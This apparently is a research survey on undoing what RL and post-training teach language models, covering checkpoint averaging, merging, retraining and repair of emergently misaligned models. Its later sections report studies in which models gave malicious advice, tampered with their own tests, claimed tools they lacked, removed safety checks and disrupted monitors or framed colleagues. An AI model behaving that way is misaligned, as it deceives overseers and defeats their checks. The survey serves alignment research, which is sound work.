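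The learning rate also complicates the comparison by Ren and colleagues, who used one five times as high for SFT as for RL, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When they fine-tuned on answers sampled from the original model instead of a fixed dataset, the change for mathematics had a length of 2.36, so text close to what the model already writes seems to change it less.

Averaging with the starting checkpoint at λ = 0.5 halves every change, whether RL altered 5% of the weights or all of them, so sparsity doesn't protect a behaviour from dilution. Sparsity matters more when merging two specialists, because changes to different weights can't directly cancel.

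### RL models that merge badly

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, reached the opposite conclusion from Ren and colleagues. They merged published mathematics models descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the MATH benchmark, the three RL models scored between 73% and 80%, but plain averages of any two scored only 61% to 63%, below the base model's 71%. Averaging worked much better for a pair of SFT models, which each scored about 86% on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 94% when averaged.

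Dilution alone can't easily explain why the merged RL models did worse than the base model, since shrinking both changes should move the result back towards it. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the directions of the changes, which were nearly perpendicular. On their account, each RL run finds its own fragile shortcut, and averaging the weights produces a model in which neither shortcut works. But the changes in WARP were also nearly perpendicular, and those models merged well. Ren and colleagues consider it an advantage of RL that its changes point in unrelated directions, because they interfere less with each other.

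The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues trained all their specialists themselves, whereas Wu, Li and colleagues used models that different teams had trained with different algorithms and data. They had only one SFT pair at each size, and they acknowledge that SFT and RL models with the same base are hard to find. Their results for 1.5-billion-parameter models are also less clear. The SFT pair's average scored higher than the mean of its parents on GSM8K but lower on MATH. Two different RL pairs have identical scores on both tests to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. I therefore put more weight on the five-task comparison, despite its warm-up.

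Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested shrinking RL's changes more directly in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They studied three agents trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for coding, tool use and remembering long texts. RL had changed 3.2%, 46.2% and 54.3% of their weights, respectively. For each agent, Yuan and colleagues took only the changes to weights that were unaltered in the other two, and added them to the starting model. This clearly improved performance on that agent's task and barely affected performance on the others. When they added the same changes at a third of their strength, performance on that agent's task dropped sharply.

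This is close to dilution at λ = 1/3, though for only part of what RL changed. No other specialist was in the mixture, so conflict can't explain the drop. Yuan and colleagues then built a merging method that averages the changes the agents share but keeps the unique ones at full strength. On a set of difficult tool-use tasks, the starting model scored 55.0 and the specialist 89.0. Merging all three agents with task arithmetic produced a model that scored 69.5, and merging them with the new method produced one that scored 91.5. Dilution weakened these RL skills, and protecting them from it helped a great deal.

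### An agent that stops acting

An agent's success also depends on how it divides its effort between thinking and acting. *M2A* merges an 8-billion-parameter coding agent with a mathematical reasoner of the same size. The agent fixes real software bugs by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps, while the reasoner writes one long solution. The paper lists both as SFT models, so the results show what merging can do to an agent, but not whether RL makes those effects more likely.

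In the simplest merge, the agent's weights stay as they are and the reasoner's change is added with strength α:

merged weights = agent weights + α · (reasoner weights − base weights)

At small α, the merged model behaved much like the original agent. As α increased, success improved within a narrow range, then the reasoning suddenly grew to nearly the maximum response length. The agent stopped interacting properly with its environment, and its success rate collapsed. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek merges showed similar thresholds, but here the extra reasoning replaced the actions needed to finish the task.

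The paper plots these sweeps as curves and gives exact figures for each method at its best setting. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues:

| Model | Issues resolved | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 44.0% | 253 | 175 |
| Reasoner | 0.2% | 1,801 | 9 |
| Task arithmetic | 47.6% | 837 | 87 |
| TIES | 39.0% | 495 | 112 |
| DARE | 22.0% | 1,219 | 69 |
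| M2A's own method | 51.2% | 327 | 178 |

Task arithmetic raised the agent's success rate by less than four points but greatly changed its behaviour. The agent took half as many steps and reasoned three times as much in each.

M2A's remedy is to remove the part of the reasoner's change that would disturb the agent at critical moments. It records the agent's internal activity near the markers that open and close its reasoning and its tool calls. For each weight matrix, it finds a set of perpendicular directions Q that span this activity, and projects the reasoner's change ΔW away from them:

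ΔW′ = ΔW · (I − QQᵀ)

For any recorded activity h, ΔW′h = 0, so the merge does not directly change how that matrix responds to h. The method also rescales the change in each layer and leaves out layers where the agent's and reasoner's changes point in less similar directions. Removing the projection hurt performance more than removing either of the other two steps. With the full method, reasoning grew steadily longer as merging strength increased, and success stayed high over a wide range of strengths.

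The merged agent also searched more before its first edit and made 17% fewer edits. In principle, developers could use a similar projection to protect a useful skill while diluting everything else. But they would have to know which internal activity the skill depends on, and the projection would also protect any disposition that used the same activity.

### Combining checkpoints from one RL run

The closest case to averaging along RL's own path is a study from October 2026. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined two checkpoints from the same run. One was accurate, and the other was slightly less accurate but wrote shorter answers. In their main experiment, the model was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner trained on mathematics, and the checkpoints came from steps 3,600 and 2,600. Here λ is the later checkpoint's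 share, and the scores are for AIME 2024:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,600 (λ = 0) | 47.5% | 7,651 |
| λ = 0.25 | 46.7% | 7,275 |
| λ = 0.5 | 44.2% | 8,028 |
| λ = 0.75 | 45.0% | 8,521 |
| Step 3,600 (λ = 1) | 50.8% | 8,065 |
| Average of three late checkpoints | 50.8% | 8,078 |
| SURGE | 54.2% | 7,798 |

The simple mixtures were slightly less accurate than either parent, and their answers didn't get steadily longer or shorter. The differences in accuracy are mostly noise. AIME has 30 problems, and a single checkpoint's accuracy varied between evaluation rounds with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. An average over four rounds is therefore uncertain by about 3 or 4 points, so the results don't show that averaging lowered or raised accuracy.

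The last row is their own method, SURGE. It subtracts the weights from before RL to isolate what each checkpoint learned, then breaks the later checkpoint's change into directions ordered by strength. It uses the later checkpoint's change along the strongest directions and the earlier checkpoint's change along the rest. The strongest directions hold about 95% of the squared length of the later checkpoint's change, but they make up 80% of the available directions, so RL had spread its effect widely.

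SURGE averaged 55.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for the later checkpoint and 51.7% for the earlier one. Its answers were 5% shorter than the later checkpoint's. It also raised a second mathematics model's accuracy by 1.8 points. The improvement on all nine benchmarks is more convincing than the AIME score alone.

One of their control experiments is more relevant to removing what RL taught. They kept only the strongest part of the later checkpoint's change and returned the rest to its value before RL. Accuracy on AIME fell from 50.8% to 44.2%, though they had removed only about 4% of the change by squared length. The result is noisy, so it is weak evidence that a skill can depend on small parts of what RL changed. A disposition could too, so removing only the largest changes might not get rid of it.

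Both checkpoints in the other mixtures had already had thousands of steps of RL, so mixing them could remove little of what the model had learned before step 2,600 and retained.

### Dispositions that both models share

None of these studies measured a goal. The puzzle and agent skills both weakened considerably when averaging or scaling shrank the weight changes behind them, which suggests that dispositions learned through RL would weaken too. But as in the earlier calculations, a disposition that was more strongly rewarded than a skill, or needed fewer correct steps, could survive at a λ where the skill had mostly disappeared.

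Merging specialists also has the same drawback as merging the Qwen3 pairs, because it can't remove what both models share. If δ_A = s + a and δ_B = s + b, where s is the shared change, their average is

θ₀ + s + ½ a + ½ b

If both specialists had learned to exploit graders through the same weight change, the merged model would keep all of that change but only half of the change behind each specialist's own skill. Averaging one specialist equally with its starting checkpoint would halve both changes.

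## Supervised retraining to recover base-model behaviour

Averaging requires an earlier checkpoint, which many developers never release. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but not their base models. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it post-trained the released models with RL techniques similar to those it used for o3, an earlier reasoning model. Anyone who wanted a plain text predictor had to train one of the released models further.

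### Turning gpt-oss-20b back into a text predictor

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, did this within two weeks of the release. He used low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a large network, which the paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

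If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so only 96,000 numbers need training. Matrix A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. The rank therefore limits how many independent changes the update can make. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

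Morris used rank 16 and adapted only the feed-forward blocks in three of the model's 24 layers. According to the model card for the resulting model, which he called *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he trained about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. The training text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. VentureBeat (2025) reports that he used around 20,000 documents and that training took four days on eight GPUs. The batch size and length limit on the model card imply at most 200 million tokens, far fewer than the 1.2 trillion in OpenLLaMA's pretraining set.

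The new model continues text instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", it wrote a list of further quiz questions. It continued a friendly greeting as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida. The model no longer reasons step by step by default, and it complies with some requests that the original would refuse. Morris also tested it on six book excerpts, and it recited three word for word.

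The retrained model can still act as an assistant, however. According to the model card, it won't behave like a base model if one uses the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. With the template, it still seems to work as an assistant, though Morris expects it to be somewhat worse than before. VentureBeat reports that it also sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt only labels one speaker as the human and the other as the assistant. It therefore passes a standard test made of ordinary web text but fails the transfer test when a prompt looks like a chat.

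### Did the original base model come back?

Morris got the idea for such a small update from a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If most of what a model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, retraining only has to change which of its abilities it uses. The book excerpts support this. The roughly 20,000 web pages Morris used are unlikely to have taught the model those passages, so it had probably memorised them in pretraining and kept them through post-training. Hoy and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues measured small effects of RL on the weights of other models, which also makes the idea plausible.

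A less ambitious explanation is that post-training, which presumably took place mostly in the chat format, may have changed how the model handles plain web text much less than how it handles chats. If so, the retraining only had to make the model treat text without chat markers as a document to continue. This would explain why so little training was enough and why the chat template restores the assistant's behaviour.

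Morris's retraining almost certainly didn't restore the original weights. His update left 21 layers unchanged and didn't touch the attention blocks of the other three. It could have restored the base weights only if OpenAI's post-training had changed nothing outside the weights he updated, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changes weights in nearly every layer. Morris doesn't claim to have restored them. He told critics that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning the probabilities the model gives to different texts.

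Nobody can check how large that error is. A natural measure is the KL divergence between the retrained model and the original base model, but computing it requires the original's probabilities, and OpenAI never released that model. Predicting web pages well wouldn't show that the error is small. Suppose RL had taught a disposition that matters only in situations found in one web page in a million. A sample of 20,000 pages would probably contain no such situation, so retraining on it would do almost nothing directly to change the disposition, and a test on more web pages would not detect it.

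The obvious experiment is to retrain a chat model whose base model is public and compare the result with that base model. VentureBeat reports that Morris planned to try his method on instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's, many of which have public base models. The model card for gpt-oss-20b-base gives no benchmark or calibration scores, and nobody seems to have published any since. Scores for the original gpt-oss-20b suggest how much capability the retraining could remove. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without tools, gpt-oss-20b scores 37% on AIME 2025 at its low reasoning setting and 92% at its high one. A model that doesn't reason at all would probably score below 37%.

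### How retraining suppresses reasoning

Experiments on other reasoning models give a better idea of what further supervised training does to such a habit. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune four models for three passes over chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no separate chain of thought. They then counted how often each model wrote a complete, non-empty chain of thought on chemistry, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming.

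Three of the four models could stop reasoning on chemistry entirely, depending on the format of the training text. How far this loss spread beyond chemistry varied widely. Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning on chemistry but still reasoned on nearly all the mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B also stopped on chemistry and, in its default format, reasoned on only 60% of the mathematics problems. It got 98% of those right, compared with 80% of all the mathematics problems, which implies about 53% on the ones where it didn't reason. Its ability to reason had apparently survived, although it may also have skipped reasoning more often on problems it found hard.

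Training text without a chain of thought can include an empty pair of thinking tags or omit the tags, and this choice sometimes determined whether a model still reasoned after retraining. For Llama-R1-8B, omitting the tags eliminated reasoning on chemistry, while including an empty pair preserved it in 71% of answers. On mathematics, however, Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning when the tags were omitted.

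Twist and colleagues also tried including the empty tags but ignoring the model's errors in predicting them, so that training never rewarded an empty chain of thought. In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, this preserved most of the reasoning on mathematics and programming and much more of it on chemistry. Much of the earlier loss of reasoning must therefore have come from learning to write the empty block. Supervised training apparently removes a habit most effectively when the examples directly contradict it, and web text contradicts few of the things an agent might do to reach a goal.

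Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, tested whether reasoning models can still reason after losing the habit of doing so. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on answers with an empty chain of thought, using either 6,761 Rust programming tasks or 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts. For comparison, they measured the average score on three unrelated benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following and science. They then forced the retrained models to write at least ten tokens in the thinking block before closing it.

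Forcing OpenThinker-7B to begin reasoning undid almost all of the damage from the Rust training. Its average on the unrelated benchmarks had fallen from 45.4 to 32.9, and forcing brought it back to 45.1. Apriel-15B fell from 58.4 to 43.4 after training on summaries and recovered to 55.4 with forcing. But OpenThinker recovered only from 20.0 to 30.4 after the summary training, having started at 46.9, and forcing made Qwen R1-D, a 7B model, slightly worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that forcing is not enough to restore performance, since no score fully returned to its original level. Still, ten forced tokens sometimes recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that retraining does not always erase what a model has learned.

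The models that had learned to reason through RL retained the behaviour better than those that had learned it by copying another model's reasoning. After the Rust training, the two RL models still reasoned in 33% and 100% of their answers on the target task, and the two copying models in 0% and 64%. After the summary training, the RL models reasoned in 35% and 100% of their answers, and the copying models in 0% and 1%. This is consistent with RL making a behaviour harder to remove by retraining, but the evidence is weak because there were only two models of each kind and the training settings differed.

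The 100% figures are for Olmo-3-7B. They seem to contradict Twist and colleagues, who found that the same model often lost valid reasoning. The two groups probably measured different failures. Feng and colleagues counted any non-empty chain of thought, while most of Olmo's failures in the Twist study were chains it started but never properly finished.

### Retraining for calibration

Supervised retraining can also target a single property, such as calibration. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose calibration-aware fine-tuning for cases where only the finished chat model is available. They blame overconfidence on "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, preference training tends to push the model's preference well above 70%. The same tendency makes the model put nearly all its probability on one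 option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is right.

Their simpler method is ordinary supervised training on the letter of the correct option y for each question x:

loss = −log π(y | x)

This loss punishes confident errors heavily. A model that gives the correct option 1% has a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.4 if it gives it 25%. The training set was 3,000 questions from three collections of exam and science questions, and the model went through it five times. Xiao and colleagues tested on other questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions. The table shows the ECE, with temperature scaling for comparison:

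| Model | Same collections: before | Temperature scaling | Retrained | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Retraining beat temperature scaling for all four models on the familiar collections, but clearly beat it for only two on ARC-Challenge. It also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on the familiar collections and 2 to 9 on ARC-Challenge, which temperature scaling can't do. However, temperature scaling did better than retraining for every model on the familiar collections when measured by class-wise ECE, which is computed from the probabilities of all the options instead of just the chosen one.

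The theory behind the method divides models by an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while remaining perfectly calibrated. A model below the threshold can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while one above it can't be perfectly calibrated, by definition. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where the threshold lies for a given architecture, so the theory can't predict which models the simple method will fix.

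For models above the threshold, the method adds a calibration penalty. The algorithm groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. If the model is 95% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, the target becomes 60%. The model also trains on the wording of the questions, because a model trained only on the penalty drifted towards random guessing, with a near-zero expected calibration error (ECE) but 25% accuracy.

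This version raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar collections from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.09. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The model probably learned something specific to the three collections, because 3,000 questions could hardly have taught it that much general knowledge.

Retraining had little effect on chat quality. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the simple method changed each model's score by at most 0.6 points. In direct comparisons with the original models, the retrained versions won between 46% and 62% of the time. This is useful for fixing calibration but discouraging for removing dispositions, because the training improved the probabilities of four answer letters and left most of what preference training had done to the models' chat behaviour in place.

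None of the four models was clearly trained with RL. Three went through DPO. Xiao and colleagues describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on shared chatbot conversations. The confidence figures apply only to single-letter answers, and extending the method to free-form answers remains future work.

### Retraining for varied answers

A model can also learn variety directly from examples of varied answers. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including opinion surveys, collections of poems and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives several examples of it. One might describe a survey and then give one person's answers to a series of questions.

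The model trains only on the outputs, here the person's answers, and not on the description or the questions:

loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | description, earlier examples, xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the input for the j-th example and yⱼ is its output. The first output depends only on the description, so the best strategy is to spread probability over all plausible answers in proportion to how common they are. For later outputs, the model should use the earlier answers to narrow its predictions. Someone who has given three conservative answers will probably give a fourth. In one sequence out of five, the method leaves out the description and doesn't train on the first output, so the model must infer the task from the examples. It goes through the data only once, because repeated passes could make it overconfident about answers it has already seen.

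The standard version starts from a base model, which makes it an alternative to ordinary post-training rather than a way of undoing it. But Sorensen and colleagues also trained a version from instruction-tuned weights, and that is the closest of their experiments to a remedy. They measured how far the models' answers were from a target distribution, such as a population's survey responses, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero for a perfect match. They also sampled 100 answers to each of 22 open tasks and counted the different valid ones. These are averages over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models:

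| Model | Divergence from target distribution | Different valid answers, description only | Different valid answers, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning from instruction-tuned | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

Retraining the instruction-tuned models reduced their divergence by 70%, to less than that of the base models. It also nearly tripled the number of different valid answers they gave when given a description but no examples. The base models did poorly without examples because most of their answers weren't valid.

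The content of the training data mattered as well as the method. When Sorensen and colleagues applied the same method to 3,900 sequences from ordinary tasks that test knowledge and skill, the divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same number of sequences from their own collection. The advantage over the base and instruction-tuned models also held at sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 10, so raising the temperature alone could not produce the same gain in variety.

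The standard version was also the best calibrated in 9 of 15 comparisons with the base and instruction-tuned models. When the Gemma models predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.015 for the base model and 0.223 for the instruction-tuned one.

The models that Sorensen and colleagues trained from base weights had the weaknesses one would expect from less of the usual post-training. On general capability tests, they did about as well as the base models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. In conversation, they often ignored specific requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering the whole range of answers may be fundamentally in tension.

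The bottom two rows of the table compare models retrained from base weights with models retrained after full instruction tuning. Both sets ended with the same average divergence, so we can't use that score to tell which models had the earlier training, let alone whether a disposition from it remains. Both also matched the target distributions better than the base models did, so the retraining can't simply have returned them to their earlier state. It taught them to give varied answers, and a model could learn that while keeping its other habits.

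### Averaging to limit the cost of retraining

Retraining on a narrow set of examples can damage other skills much more than these results suggest. Training OpenThinker on Reddit summaries lowered its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 84.8 to 14.7. Low-rank adaptation limits such losses but doesn't prevent them. When Feng and colleagues trained OpenThinker on Rust tasks, its average score on the unrelated benchmarks fell by 12.5 points with low-rank adaptation and by 34.1 points when they trained all the weights.

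They limited the damage by averaging the retrained model with the original reasoning model. Here the retrained model is the later checkpoint, so λ is its share, and lowering λ dilutes the retraining instead of the RL. They looked for the largest λ at which the mixture still reasoned on every example in a calibration set of several hundred. This was cheap, because the first 20 or so tokens show whether a model has started to reason. The table gives the average effect on all four models, including RL on the same tasks for comparison:

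| | Rust score | Unrelated benchmarks | Answers with reasoning | Summary score | Unrelated benchmarks | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | +6.1 | −3.9 | 49% | +3.2 | −12.7 | 34% |
| Retrained, then averaged | +5.6 | +0.6 | 99.7% | +2.6 | −1.9 | 99.7% |
| RL | +1.3 | +1.7 | 100% | −26.1 | +0.4 | 100% |

On average, merging preserved most of the gain from retraining and removed most of the loss elsewhere, for about 25 cents more per model. Training with RL preserved other skills at least as well but cost $26 to $47 per model. It also failed badly on summaries, where each model's original version acted as the judge. Feng and colleagues attribute this to poor grading, since the two worst-affected models often failed to rate human summaries above their own or to give a readable score.

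Merging lowered some scores by more than the average suggests. Retraining raised Qwen R1-D's Rust score from 30.6 to 50.1, but merging then reduced it to 41.6, losing almost half the gain. Olmo never stopped reasoning, so the search selected λ = 1, which left the retrained model unchanged.

OpenThinker's summary results depart furthest from the straight-line approximation. Merging kept 56% of the gain in summary quality and recovered 98% of the lost mathematics performance, compared with the 44% expected from a straight line. This is probably because most of the mathematics loss came from the model not reasoning, and reasoning returns abruptly once λ falls below a certain value. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 mixtures showed similar thresholds for the closing tag.

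Stopping the retraining early was a poor substitute for training to the end and then averaging the weights, which kept more of what the model had learned. In five of the six cases where a model lost its reasoning, the share of answers with reasoning fell below 90% within the first quarter of training, when the model had learned little of the new task. Stopping at that point left the Rust score 7 points and the summary score 11 points below full retraining.

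Feng and colleagues designed their rule to preserve what earlier training had taught, so someone trying to remove a disposition would have to change it. They could retrain the model to suppress the disposition, then average the result with the original model to recover lost skills, choosing the smallest λ at which the disposition still doesn't appear. But this would leave the model just past the point where the behaviour disappears from the calibration set. Even if the behaviour appeared in none of 750 test answers, its true rate could be about 0.4%, and a prompt unlike those in the test could raise it much further.

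## Repairing misaligned models with good data or weight subtraction

The retraining experiments so far aimed to restore calibration, variety or plain text prediction, and none started from an obviously harmful model. Researchers can create such a model by training on a narrow kind of bad example, which can cause broadly harmful behaviour known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

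Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. They asked the models 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

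To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. The feature with the most influence on misalignment responded mainly to quotes from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad examples makes it more likely to imitate the kind who would write them. If so, a little training on good examples might restore the usual character.

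### OpenAI's repair experiment

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps. The 35 steps add up to 140 examples, though the paper puts the total for secure code at 120 in one place and 200 in another. All of these totals are far below the 6,000 examples that had caused the misalignment.

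The repair looked less complete on other measures. All of a wider set of bad behaviours became rarer, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the bad training more effectively, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its spread to other topics. A developer who used health advice and then tested the model only on the 44 questions would miss this difference.

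They also warn that their results apply only to this type of misaligned behaviour and don't imply that light fine-tuning can fix every type. Another of their experiments supports the warning. It used a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which sometimes recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems and had a misalignment score of 7%. Fine-tuning this model on harmless human-written data, or on synthetic examples of reward hacking, raised the score as much as threefold.

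*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four kinds of data for repairing emergently misaligned models: corrected medical advice, corrected financial advice, general exam questions, and a task in which the model recognises its own writing. Averaged over three models and three kinds of bad data, misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original models' 0.03.

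However, some of these quick repairs may be partly an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a handful of good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Which good data works

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared different kinds of repair data under more equal conditions. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples, using a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. The resulting model's answers to a set of general questions were misaligned 28.5% of the time, counting only coherent answers.

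He then continued training for 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first paired a quarter of the original medical questions with corrected answers. The second had correct answers to other medical questions, and the third had ordinary chat with answers about as long as the corrections. The table averages three training runs for each. I calculated the quality scores for the first four rows from the differences he reports.

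| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Original Qwen model, for comparison | 0.6% | 85.5 |

Training on ordinary chat halved the misalignment, and training on correct medical answers removed over 90% of it. The correct answers worked about equally well whether or not they addressed the same questions as the bad advice. This is encouraging, because a developer may know roughly what kind of training went wrong without being able to find the examples responsible. But neither set of medical answers restored quality to its original level.

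Chat examples may have worked less well because the misaligned model already predicted them well, which left little for training to correct. Their average loss fell only from 0.63 to 0.57, while the loss on the medical corrections fell from about 1.5 to below 1.2. As in the experiments by Twist and colleagues, retraining apparently works best when the examples contradict what the model would have written. General exam questions may have worked in the other study because training on them also penalises wrong answers.

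Epifano also tried changing the bad training data before the first round of fine-tuning. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers only reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 26.8%, while replacing them with correct answers reduced it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers reduced it to 26.3%, and replacing half reduced it to 14.1%. A model seems to need examples of the right behaviour as well as fewer examples of the wrong one.

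Standard capability tests would have missed most of this. Across 17 versions of the model, accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, stayed within 0.31 percentage points of the original's. Yet when GPT-4o graded written medical answers, the original model scored 93 and the misaligned one no more than 40. Several remedies in earlier sections seemed to reduce capabilities only slightly, partly because researchers measured the loss with multiple-choice questions.

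In a separate experiment on reward hacking, Epifano trained the same Qwen model on 605 demonstrations of cheating on tasks with a flawed scoring rule, mixed with 605 harmless examples. On new tasks of the same kinds, the trained model cheated 71% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations before training left the rate at 71%. Replacing that quarter with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered the rate to 39%, and replacing it with honest attempts at other tasks lowered the rate to 36%.

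This result is weaker than it looks. The average hacking score fell by 21.0 points compared with deletion, just short of the 21.3 that Epifano had set in advance as the criterion for success. The experiment changed the data before training, so it doesn't show whether honest examples can repair a model that already cheats. The model also learned from demonstrations instead of RL, and it never became broadly misaligned. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0.8% and 1.4%, so a test of general questions would have revealed almost nothing wrong with a model that cheated on most tasks where it could.

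### Models that became misaligned through RL

RL can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance. The models became more misaligned as training went on, and some began to describe themselves in their chains of thought as a "bad boy" or another persona. Models rewarded for correct answers did not become misaligned.

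The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training had made no such difference when the researchers used SFT. They suspect that the starting model matters more in RL because RL reinforces the model's own outputs. RL also gives far less information than SFT, since each answer receives only a score. Because scores were enough to produce broad misalignment, they think it is probably easy for a model to learn, perhaps because the model already represents something like it. RL may also cause stronger misalignment than SFT. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a study of open models in which RL with a language model as grader produced stronger misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples.

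A grader that a model learns to cheat is a more realistic cause of misalignment than rewarding bad advice, which is rather artificial. One such OpenAI model, from the o3-mini family, learned to tamper with the tests for its code and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. It scored 0% on the 44 questions. But it was more likely than a model trained under a stricter grader to pretend it had used tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Wang and colleagues ran their repair experiment only on the GPT-4o trained by SFT, not on any of these RL models.

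#### The UK AI Security Institute's models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce, in open models, an experiment in which Anthropic's models had learned to hack coding tasks and then become broadly misaligned. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on programming problems with three loopholes, such as making the program exit before the tests run. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them.

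With the prompt, all four models learned to hack at most settings. With the documents, only the two Olmo models did. In both of its runs, the smaller one had a higher average misalignment rate than any model trained with the prompt alone:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
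| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

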